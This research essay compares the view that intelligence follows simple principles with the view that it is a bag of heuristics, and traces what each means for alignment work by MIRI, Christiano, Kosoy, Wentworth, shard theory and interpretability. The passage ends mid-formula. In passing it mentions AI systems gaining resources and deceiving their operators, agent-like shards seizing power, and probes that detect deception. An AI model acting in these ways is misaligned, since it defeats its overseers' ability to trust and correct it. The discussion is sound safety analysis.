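# How the simple-principles and bag-of-heuristics views of intelligence shape AI alignment strategy

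## What do the two views of intelligence claim?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is. On the simple-principles view, a few compact principles govern intelligence, and a theory could state them, much as Newton's laws state how bodies move. On the heuristics view, also called the "bag of heuristics" view, intelligence is a large collection of learned rules, each good for a limited range of cases, and the collection has no short description. The disagreement affects which research looks worth doing. A compact theory might let researchers prove things about an AI system before anyone builds it, whereas if intelligence is a bag of heuristics, they would have to study each system after it is trained.

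In *How intelligible is intelligence*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, or are necessarily "a conglomerate of special case solutions". In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo framed much the same question as a choice between a comparison with physics and one with biology.

### Momentum or fitness

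Momentum is mass times velocity, whether the object is a billiard ball or a planet. Physicists can prove things about it, for example that two colliding bodies keep the same total momentum if nothing else acts on them. Evolutionary fitness is just as useful to biologists, but they cannot calculate a particular beetle's fitness from a short list of traits. A thick coat helps in one climate and harms in another, so a full account of an organism's fitness would have to include its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo did not attribute this difficulty to a gap in current knowledge.

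Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. People with this view find it natural to think that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal theory of decision-making, and that contradictory preferences are a serious flaw even when they do no visible harm. Ngo did not count AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, as such a theory of intelligence, because it works by brute force and describes intelligence no better than physics describes biology.

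Ngo leaned towards comparing intelligence to biological fitness, because intelligence is messy in humans and animals, and also in neural networks, the nearest copy anyone has made. He granted that human minds, though messy, cope with domains that evolution never prepared them for, which seems to require something general. But animals can also thrive in habitats their ancestors never saw, and people don't take this as evidence that an equation could describe fitness.

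Abram Demski, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of idealised reasoners and decision-makers as a basis for alignment, objected. He agreed that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but denied that this matters much. Evolutionary biologists study fitness even though it has no formula, because the theory of evolution explains what very different animals have in common. A theory of rational agents could be worth having for the same reason.

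This seems right, and it points to a weakness in the original comparison. Natural selection is among the simplest principles in science. Organisms vary, offspring inherit the variations, and variations that help reproduction spread. But the products of selection are complicated and hard to describe briefly, so asking whether evolution is "simple" is unclear unless we specify whether we mean the principle or its products.

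Ngo answered by splitting his idea into two hypotheses, and by 2020 he preferred this version to the original. The first hypothesis is about how lawlike the best description of intelligence at work will be. The second is about whether "perfect rationality" has a definite meaning, even given the best theory of intelligence that anyone will ever find. Fitness shows how the answers can differ. Biologists have a good theory of fitness, but the idea of a perfectly fit organism, such as one that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring, makes no sense within it. Ngo mainly objected to research that starts from perfect rationality. He expected more from studying how intelligence functions in actual systems, much as physicists could relate voltage, current and resistance before they knew that a current is a flow of electrons. Demski disagreed with this description of his field, agent foundations.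 He thought its researchers had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from older decision theory and had been trying to adapt it to reasoners with limited computing power.

### Networks, heuristics and description length

Both views have to account for neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In a language model, the inputs represent text and the outputs are probabilities for what comes next. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Programmers write the code for this procedure but not the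 weights it produces, so they do not write the rules by which the finished network works.

A heuristic is a rule that covers a limited range of cases and is often, but not always, right. In psychology, the word refers to mental shortcuts. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) describes these shortcuts as saving computation, producing good-enough solutions and failing in systematic ways. A well-known example of such a failure is the Linda problem. After reading a description of a politically active woman, many people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

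Inside a neural network, a heuristic is a small, mechanical rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* traced most of a language model's basic arithmetic to one part of the network, and within it to a sparse set of important neurons. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the input numbers and promotes the answers that go with it. The hypothesis is that the model has no general procedure for arithmetic and that many such neurons together produce its answers. The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis extends this from arithmetic to everything a model does. A group of students used the phrase in 2024 to describe Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

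Addition also illustrates what "short description" means. Suppose a program must add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It could store every answer in a table, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. Or it could use the method children learn at school, which needs only a table of 10 × 10 = 100 entries for adding single digits and an instruction to work from right to left, carrying a 1 whenever a column totals ten or more. The two programs agree on all 10,000 sums, so no test within that range could tell them apart. But the large table has no entry for 100 + 1 and would need a million entries to cover numbers up to 999, while the school method works for those numbers unchanged.

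A bag of heuristics for addition would lie between the two. One rule might be that two numbers ending in 5 give an answer ending in 0. Another might be that a number in the forties plus a number in the thirties gives something from 70 to 88. Enough overlapping rules like these would leave only one possible answer for each sum. The collection could be much shorter than the full table but would still be far longer than the carrying rule, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work for three-digit numbers.

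The description length of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Its formal version is Kolmogorov complexity:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is any program that makes U print x and stop, and |p| is the program's length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing the programming language alters K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, so the choice of computer or language makes little difference for large objects. No program can compute K in general. Anyone can show that an object has a short description by producing one, but failing to find one proves little, which matters when someone claims that a network has no short description.

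Training never covers every case. If a network sees 6,000 of the 10,000 sums, the carrying rule fits all of them, but so does a table with those 6,000 answers and random numbers everywhere else. Which of the two the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of solution a learning system tends towards when the data allow several. Some bias is unavoidable. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that any learning algorithm that generalises better on some kinds of data must generalise worse on others. Designers sometimes build in a bias deliberately, for example by giving an image network a structure that treats a cat the same way in the left corner as in the right. Often the bias is an unintended side effect of the training method.

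### Four separate claims

Someone who says that intelligence is simple may mean any of four things:

- The learning procedure is simple. A short program, given enough data and computing power, produces intelligence.
- The learned solution is simple. What the system has acquired by the end of training has a short description of its own.
- A well-defined ideal of rationality exists, which real systems can approach more or less closely.
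- Ability is general. One and the same capacity underlies success at very different tasks.

None of these logically implies another, though evidence for one may make another more likely. The easiest example is a simple procedure that produces a complicated result. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published microgpt, about 200 lines of code that train and run a small language model. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes its opening comment: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The resulting model has 4,192 weights, according to *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs*, while large models run the same core loop with hundreds of billions. A usable system needs more code. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that Karpathy's earlier nanochat, a small but complete chatbot, takes around 8,000 lines. That code would fill perhaps 160 printed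 pages, while a hundred billion weights, at 500 to the page, would fill 200 million.

The weights might still have a short description despite their number, since a short rule can generate a long table. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) gave a reason to think that they have none. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students readily understand, define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording could not say how it tells a cat from a dog, although they could inspect every weight. They attributed this to how much the network must store about the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle yields these facts, so a system that has them must store them. Games are a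 more controlled example. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to value a position in Go, and any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

This argument works well for facts but less well for skills. Facts about balloons can't be compressed, but a method for reasoning about them might be, and a network could contain a compact method along with an enormous number of specific facts. Networks' weights are also fairly redundant. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) mentions a method for training networks that perform as well with only a fraction of the weights, and a finding that as many as 95% of a model's weights could be predicted from the other 5%. If that held for a model with a hundred billion weights, the description would still be long,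 because five billion weights would remain. Lillicrap and Kording themselves left open that someone may find an intermediate language in which trained networks are easy to describe.

The phrase "no short description" also needs qualifying, as AlphaZero shows. This DeepMind program learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of Go and the learning algorithm are both short, and a program containing them and the seed for its random choices would reproduce the trained weights. The large network therefore has a short description in the strict sense of Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues regard it as plainly wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The heuristics view needs a similar limit on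 computing power to be worth discussing. It should mean that no short description would let someone predict what a network will do without, in effect, training it again.

A complicated process can also produce a simple solution. The carrying rule in arithmetic can be stated in one sentence, but people needed many centuries of working with counting boards and competing notations to find it.

Perfect play in Go is exactly defined as choosing, in every position, the move that leads to the best result if neither player makes a mistake from then on. A short program could find that move given an impractically long time, but good practical play still has no known compact description. Natural selection, by contrast, is a simple procedure that does not lead to a perfect organism.

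Researchers disagree about whether intelligence can be general. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, dismissed the notion of general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models have an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A 2026 paper from LeCun's side argued that the human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

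Both claims may well be correct. There are more than 10^308 ways to assign a yes or a no to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, and nearly all of them are arbitrary tables that no one would want to learn. Any finite system covers a vanishing share of such problems, so the small fraction is weak evidence about generality in the sense people care about. Hassabis was describing what a system could learn, which is closer to a claim about the learning procedure than about a trained model's abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, focus more on actual performance. They expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and to mix real insight with surprising errors even within one domain, so that a single scale from less to more intelligent misdescribes it.

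Advocates of simple principles often hold only some of the four claims. Goyal and Bengio find it a fascinating hypothesis that a few principles could explain intelligence, "rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics". They add that the principles would not be enough to predict what a brain does, just as the laws of physics are not enough to predict a complex system without a great deal of computation. They are therefore claiming that the procedure is simple, while accepting that the solution is complex. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) proposes two principles and rejects any formulated in quantities that are intractable to compute, which would rule out an ideal like AIXI. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence can be understood in principle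 but compares present-day AI to alchemy. One can believe that a science of AI is possible and still think that nobody can interpret the networks that exist now.

### Realism and pluralism

Philosophers have drawn a related but different distinction. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places AI researchers on a spectrum. At one end, intelligence realists hold that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that one can rank systems by how well they approximate it. At the other end, intelligence pluralists hold that there are many capacities, that each is tied to the body and environment it developed in, and that there is no common standard for comparing them.

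A formula from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Oldenburg and colleagues use as an example of realism, makes the commitment easy to see:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

The intelligence Υ of an agent π is the weighted sum of the values V it achieves across all environments μ, where each environment has a weight w. Adding these values requires assuming that success at chess and at finding food in a forest can be measured on the same scale.

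Pluralists cite animals such as the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This method suits featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists think the shared problem exists only in the analyst's description. It is hard to see what observation could settle this disagreement. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty for pluralism: if every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

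Their spectrum only partly matches the simple-principles and heuristics views. Realism combines the claim about an ideal with the claim that ability is general, but it barely addresses whether a trained network has a short description. Someone could think large language models are entirely bags of heuristics and still rank them on one scale, because a large enough set of heuristics might cover almost everything people do. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for such mixed positions. For example, a researcher may believe in one universal process but test each domain separately because no universal measure is currently practical.

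Their most useful observation is that realists and pluralists each find support in the same results. The main example is scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's error and its size, data or computation. Realists see steady improvement across many tasks as a sign of convergence on a universal algorithm, while pluralists see it as a sign that developers have become good at optimising for their own benchmarks. When a model fails at planning, realists see a missing component that engineers can add, and pluralists see a mismatch between statistical pattern-matching and human thought.

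Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the realist reading with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. They illustrate the pluralist reading with Melanie Mitchell's 2021 essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, which warns against treating narrow successes as first steps towards general intelligence. The texts are not an ideal pair, because Mitchell was writing two years before GPT-4 and could not take the later results into account.

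Evidence can help resolve some disagreements of this kind, such as the one over emergent abilities. Some skills seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, and realists have interpreted these jumps as real changes in reasoning ability. Critics reply that the jumps can come from pass-or-fail scoring. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time passes about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and one that does so 95% of the time passes about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A modest, steady gain per step can therefore look like a sudden jump. Realists and pluralists can measure together whether accuracy per step rises smoothly as models grow, even if they disagree about what intelligence is.

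## Which approaches to alignment depend on which view?

Alignment researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows which view of intelligence is right. In 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described how MIRI and Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, disagreed about this choice. Christiano wanted to learn how to align "messy" AI, the kind that gradient descent happens to find by adjusting a neural network's weights. MIRI wanted "principled" AI, designed from theories similar to Bayesian probability theory, which prescribes how to revise beliefs given new evidence.

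### Messy or principled AI

According to Taylor, both sides thought that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and deceive its operators. Both also expected that patching one failure would usually lead to another.

MIRI's researchers argued that something can look hopelessly messy until somebody works out which algorithm would produce it. Taylor's example was minimax, a method for playing games such as chess. The player assumes that the opponent will always find the most damaging reply, then picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. People could have discovered minimax by watching themselves think about a game. Anyone who builds a minimax player can explain its moves, because a sufficiently patient person would choose the same moves for the same reasons. MIRI's researchers hoped to understand intelligence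 in general this way, so that they would know why an AI system was acting as it did. They distrusted any claim that a system was aligned if it came without this kind of explanation.

Mathematicians are more confident in some unproved statements than in others, and a theory of reasoning should explain how much confidence is justified. Training a network does not provide such a theory. A network that predicts which statements are true must deal with this uncertainty somehow, but its builders learn nothing about how it does so, because the method is hidden in the weights.

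Christiano's reasons were partly about competition. Safety researchers are a small part of the AI field, so they are unlikely to find their own route to powerful AI that keeps up with everyone else's. He therefore wanted a way to make an aligned version of any capability. If an unaligned system is competent because gradient descent found weights that score well, the aligned system should be competent for the same reason. He also expected the details of good reasoning to be about as messy as biology. Researchers had often tried to formalise how people think, and the resulting programs were not always the most capable.

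Christiano also thought that a technical problem is usually either solvable or impossible for a reason that someone can find. For example, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that a model trained on one kind of data will work on a visibly different kind, because nothing in the training data distinguishes models that will work on the new data from models that won't. If alignment ran into an obstacle like this, knowing exactly what it was would help persuade AI developers that they had to coordinate.

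The two sides came closest to agreeing on tasks that give no quick feedback. Astronomers make predictions about distant galaxies that nobody can visit, so some simple rules of reasoning seem to work far beyond the cases people can check. Christiano mostly agreed with MIRI about this and favoured theoretical work on it. Taylor thought the two programmes might complement each other. Theorists could find a good reasoning algorithm that was far too slow to use, and Christiano's methods could then train a practical system to imitate it.

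MIRI's pessimism about messy AI also drew on the claim that ability is general. In September 2021, Ngo and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed whether an AI could become much better than people at science without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. He thought that training for one ability would produce the other too. Ngo replied that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do various reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, but he allowed that a wide enough collection of such patterns might prove a hard theorem without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

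Yudkowsky thus accepted something like the heuristics view of one network, while holding that ability is general in the systems he feared. The comparison with cars holds only to the extent that doing science resembles gaining power, which Ngo doubted. But the comparison explains why someone at MIRI could think that messy AI would work and still not want to build it.

### Agent foundations without perfect rationality

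Agent foundations grew out of MIRI's side of the dispute. Its researchers hope to use their theory to design AI systems, or at least to judge other people's designs. This plan most obviously depends on the existence of a well-defined ideal of rationality. If Ngo is right that "perfect rationality" may have no definite meaning, the field could be studying something that doesn't exist.

Abram Demski replied that his view of the research would hardly change if he became a firm sceptic about such an ideal. He compared the research with computer security, where an engineer needs an argument that rests on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. If five independent assumptions each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 95%. With fifty, it falls to about 61%. The engineer does not need an exact model of the attacker, and a system that relies on one is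 probably less safe. Similarly, a theory of agents could supply an argument with few assumptions even if it never predicted in detail what an agent would do.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the same discussion, thought this reply relied too heavily on an imprecise theory. A programmer who writes "x + y" can ignore the circuits that carry out the addition, because each layer between the program and the circuits behaves almost exactly as specified. Engineers can stack many such layers, but a less precise theory usually supports only one step. For instance, knowing about natural selection lets doctors conclude that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but nobody derives a long series of further results from that conclusion. Shah thought MIRI's theories would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to inform the design of advanced AI, and that this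 was too many steps.

Daniel Filan, who also took part, answered that layers can be built to tolerate faults. A computer, for example, can be designed to keep running when some of its transistors fail. Demski accepted Shah's view that the disagreement is about whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to support several layers. This seems a better question than whether rationality is "real". It also shows that if agent foundations does without a perfect ideal, as Demski's reply allows, it needs a theory whose errors stay small when other people build on it.

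The limits of real computers make such a theory harder to find. The familiar way to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ steps. Better methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4, but they are more complicated. One participant concluded that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, so the best reasoning a real machine can do may be impossible to describe briefly. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, replied that multiplication likely has either an understandable method that reaches the best possible speed, or methods that become endlessly more complicated as they approach it, which mathematicians could also prove. A theory of intelligence could similarly describe how much computation intelligence requires. Such a theory of limits would be much less useful for predicting what a particular trained network will do.

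Shah also doubted that research on ideal agents would produce results soon enough to affect real systems. He agreed that people could learn more about ideal agents, and partly agreed that this would help them build AI they understood better. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but he worked on the assumption that the theory would be ready in time because he was even more pessimistic about succeeding without it.

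MIRI eventually gave up on that assumption as an institution. Alignment research had been its main work for most of its more than twenty years, but according to its project overview, *Research*, it decided in 2024 that such research was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time". Its strategy update that year put policy and communications ahead of research, though it still does a little alignment research. It now tries to persuade policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and proposes an international agreement to do so.

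This is evidence about the pace of the work but only weak evidence about intelligence, since a compact theory could exist and still take fifty years to find. Even if no such theory exists, parts of agent foundations should remain useful. MIRI's researchers introduced corrigibility, the property of cooperating when developers intervene to correct a mistake. Developers can want this property in a bag of heuristics too, and the field's theorems remain true wherever their assumptions hold.

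### Kosoy's theory of learning agents

Kosoy is trying to produce the kind of precise theory that Shah doubted. She compares it to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they require. Complexity theory rarely gives a programmer the best algorithm for a task, but it shows which tasks are too hard to solve quickly in every case. Cryptographers rely on it to argue that a code is secure.

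In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy sets out to create a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. Researchers could then prove, within a mathematical model, that a design is aligned. The design could still be unsafe if the model's assumptions were false, but the proof would reduce the problem to checking them. She thinks experiments alone cannot do this, because without a theory nobody knows how far their results extend to larger systems or new methods.

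The agenda starts with the idealised agent AIXI, which considers every program that might be generating what it observes, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so Kosoy needs a version for agents with limited resources. AIXI's reward also depends on its own observations. Kosoy wants her version to cover goals about things the agent never observes, since a person can care about how many strangers have malaria.

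Irreversible mistakes cause a deeper problem. Suppose that in one possible world, action A leads to a good state forever and action B to a bad one, while in another world the reverse is true. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, because its first action permanently settles the outcome. So no learning algorithm can be guaranteed to do nearly as well in both worlds as an agent that knew the answer. Learning theorists often assume that such traps don't exist, but the real world has them.

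Kosoy gives a general argument for working on all these gaps. If people do not understand some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it will probably be too weak to protect humanity from other AI. An AI that has it will probably be misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it when they cannot explain the mechanism. This argument is convincing if designers must hit that target from first principles, but less so if training can correct errors along the way, as it does for skills that nobody can explain. The argument therefore assumes part of what Christiano disputed.

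The agenda needs a well-defined ideal that still makes sense for agents with limited computing power. It does not need today's networks to have short descriptions, although a link between the ideal and those networks would help. Kosoy is currently studying how learning algorithms could exploit the fact that the world is made of recurring parts. She hopes this will either explain why deep learning generalises or lead to competitive algorithms with stronger guarantees. If no general ideal exists, the results about particular classes of environment would still hold, and the vocabulary would still be useful, much as engineers use "heat" and "work" in conversation without calculating anything.

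Kosoy was fairly optimistic in 2023 that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time, with most of the work still to come. The effort remains tiny. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, with MIRI among its funders. Kosoy was asking for money to hire a third researcher, but the proposal raised nothing. Her list of posts shows that she announced two papers in 2025. Very few people are looking for such a theory, so slow progress is weak evidence that no such theory exists.

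### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth also believes that theory must come first, but he looks for simplicity in the world rather than in minds. In a box of gas, each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so an observer can soon predict almost nothing about the gas except what follows from its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, as long as neither knows the starting positions perfectly, so both would have reason to use energy as a concept.

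The natural abstractions hypothesis is that this happens widely, so that many different minds, including neural networks, end up with similar concepts. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth explains how alignment could use this. Researchers would first learn to recognise such concepts inside a network. They would then find one that expresses what people want and make it the goal of the network's own planning process. He calls this last step "retargeting the search".

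Wentworth used to share the common objection that the world is too messy for any set of clean concepts, but Uri Alon's book on biological circuits changed his mind. Random mutations could connect almost any gene regulator to any other, yet the networks that evolution produces are full of understandable patterns. Wentworth thinks researchers often mistake a bad description for a complicated object. For example, someone who describes a neural network as a decision tree will need a gigantic tree, and may wrongly conclude that the network has no simpler description. His argument is a good reason to be cautious about claims that something is irreducibly complex, but it does not show that a better description always exists.

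Approximate concepts would be enough for Wentworth, provided they don't break down under pressure. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they only ensure that the signal has zero correlation with the secret, an adversary may still recover the secret from subtler statistical patterns. If the signal has zero mutual information with the secret, no analysis of the signal will reveal the secret, because mutual information measures every kind of statistical dependence. Wentworth wants definitions this robust for the concepts that matter in alignment.

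Wentworth's main mathematical result so far concerns two agents that make the same predictions using different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variables can be translated into the other's. Roughly, the variable must be recoverable from any one of several separate parts of the system, and the parts must carry no further information about each other once its value is known. A gas's temperature comes close to meeting these conditions, since it can be measured from a sample at either end of the box.

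The theorem assumes Bayesian agents that already make the same predictions, but real networks and people meet neither condition exactly. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the programme, separates the hypothesis that many minds learn similar concepts from the hypothesis that a particular mathematical description captures those concepts. The first could be true even if the second is false.

Approaches based on natural abstractions depend on part of the claim that the learned solution is simple, namely that a network's knowledge has a manageable description in terms of the right concepts. Retargeting the search also requires the network to contain a planning process separate enough from its goals that someone could replace the goals. If planning is spread over thousands of special rules, there is nothing to retarget, although researchers could still use shared concepts to translate what the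 network represents.

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says he has not found the next one. He understands how structure arises in physical systems better than how networks come to represent it. Replies to the update raised two serious objections. The first was that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI would have no reason to share them unless it resembled a brain, as in Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI. The second was that people may draw technical diagrams, which Wentworth cites as a hint that systems have natural high-level descriptions, only of things they can follow. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. If so, textbooks look neat partly because they leave out what is too complicated to diagram.

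### Aligning whatever works

Christiano gave his side of the dispute a name in 2016, when he wrote about "prosaic" AI, which matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that developers would build it, in which case researchers already knew roughly which methods to align and had no reason to wait.

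Christiano's plan assumes that the learning procedure is simple, or at least that people already have most of it. The plan allows for a messy learned solution but does not require one, since a network that turned out to contain a tidy algorithm would be no harder to align, and probably easier. Christiano thought the work would be useful even if the assumption about the learning procedure were wrong, because whatever replaced current methods would probably borrow many of their techniques.

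The plan relies on careful supervision of a small sample. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, spending one second on each. If people spend a day examining each of ten decisions, they can give those ten far more thought than the system did. They can also use other AI systems to help, and so supervise more capable systems step by step. But the system has to behave in the other 999,990 cases as it did in those ten. It might not if the other cases are visibly different in kind, which is Christiano's example of an impossible problem.

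Taylor pointed out that turning every capability into an aligned one may be much harder than building a single good AI. Wei Dai, who commented on her account, was more pessimistic than either side. He expected many small disadvantages rather than one fundamental obstacle. An AI that must consult people or work out what they value is more complicated than one with a crude goal, so it takes more work to design and has more weaknesses to protect. If this is right, researchers could spend years looking for an impossibility proof, find none, and still build an aligned system that nobody chooses to use.

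In 2026 Christiano judged that his picture from ten years earlier described current AI well. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He now thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and that it should make up most alignment work. He has returned to lead ARC, which looks for mechanistic explanations of how networks behave, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. His emphasis on understanding brings him closer to MIRI's old position, though he wants to understand trained networks rather than the ideal agents MIRI studied.

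### Shards and character

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, makes a stronger claim about what training produces. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby drinks some juice, and the pleasure strengthens whatever led the baby to grab the juice in front of it. Later the baby happens to turn round, sees more juice and drinks it, so turning towards juice also becomes a habit. As the baby learns to predict the effects of its movements, these habits develop into simple plans. Other rewards create other shards, and the competing shards determine which plan the baby follows.

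In shard theory, a reward strengthens the computations that preceded it and does not automatically become the learner's goal. The result depends heavily on the order of events, so developers might get good values by choosing early training carefully, even if they can't write those values down. In an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent optimiser or a mixture of desires that different contexts bring out. Shard theory favours the mixture, and it can be right only if the learned solution is not simple, at least where values are concerned.

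Ngo complained that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. In his view, it mostly restates the default assumption of many machine-learning researchers, that a network is a set of heuristics, and doesn't explain how heuristics combine into something that pursues goals. Another critic objected that shard theory starts with rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other. The original puzzle of how a bag of heuristics could turn into an agent therefore arises again for each shard.

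Turner answered that he had always meant more than a collection of shallow statistical rules. He was interested in how rules interlock and gradually build up intelligence, and in the order in which they form. He accepted that there was a substantial gap, and said he had burned out before getting beyond introductory material and had turned to experiments. In one of these, on a small network that solves mazes, he found some evidence for several shards that respond to different situations, but this leaves Ngo's question open. In 2026 shard theory seems to be more a vocabulary for describing trained models than a worked-out programme.

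Shard theory does not clearly predict that a mixture of shards will last. A 2022 summary of its main theses includes the expectation that the more agent-like shards will seize power from the rest. If they do, the mixture is a stage on the way to a coherent agent. The theory's advice about early training could still be sound, because early training would influence which shards gain control.

Developers who train a model's character take a more practical approach. They write down how the model should behave, show it examples and reward answers that fit. Character training needs part of the learned solution to be simple, with a few dispositions governing conduct in many situations, even though the method requires no theory of intelligence and so seems to suit the heuristics view. For example, if the model learns separate rules against explaining how to make a poison and how to forge a cheque,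 neither rule covers a harm that the developers never thought of, whereas a disposition to avoid hurting people would. If the model learns only case by case, developers can still train it on more cases and monitor the rest, but they lose most of their reason to trust it in new situations.

These assumptions are unusually explicit for a related method, inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not learn to misbehave in general. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists assumptions the method may rely on, including that models learn roughly human concepts, that alignment is a "superficial feature", and that training for wanted behaviour also discourages unwanted behaviour. Character training plausibly needs similar assumptions. These are all claims about how training generalises, and someone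 who fully accepts the bag-of-heuristics view has little reason to believe them.

Training of this kind is now a large part of how developers align their models. In reply to Christiano's 2026 estimate, one critic argued that most alignment work consists of building training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that the resulting models act much as one would expect if developers had trained them only for useful abilities. Christiano was more optimistic that such methods would work on much more capable systems, though he did not argue the point at length.

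### Studying what training produces

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, appeals to people who hold either view. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* criticises most AI engineers for giving up on understanding minds, but says interpretability could be a foundation for a future science of them. Someone who expects no general theory has even more reason to examine each network directly.

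Interpretability research relies more on networks being simple when it aims to explain more of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Explaining an entire network in this way requires the learned solution to have a description short enough for people to use.

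Some researchers no longer aim to explain a network fully. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes work with lighter tools such as probes and steering. Probes are small classifiers that detect a particular property from a network's internal activity, and steering alters that activity to change the network's behaviour. A probe for deception can be useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network. This work needs only some local regularity in the network, but it gives up the strongest reason for interpretability, which was that a full explanation would show what a network does in untested situations.

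Singular learning theory tries to give a compact account of how messy solutions form. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1 and 6. Some solutions can vary in many such ways without getting worse, so they occupy more of the space of possible weights. For an idealised Bayesian learner with n training examples, the theory compares solutions by a quantity that is approximately

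F ≈ nL + λ log n

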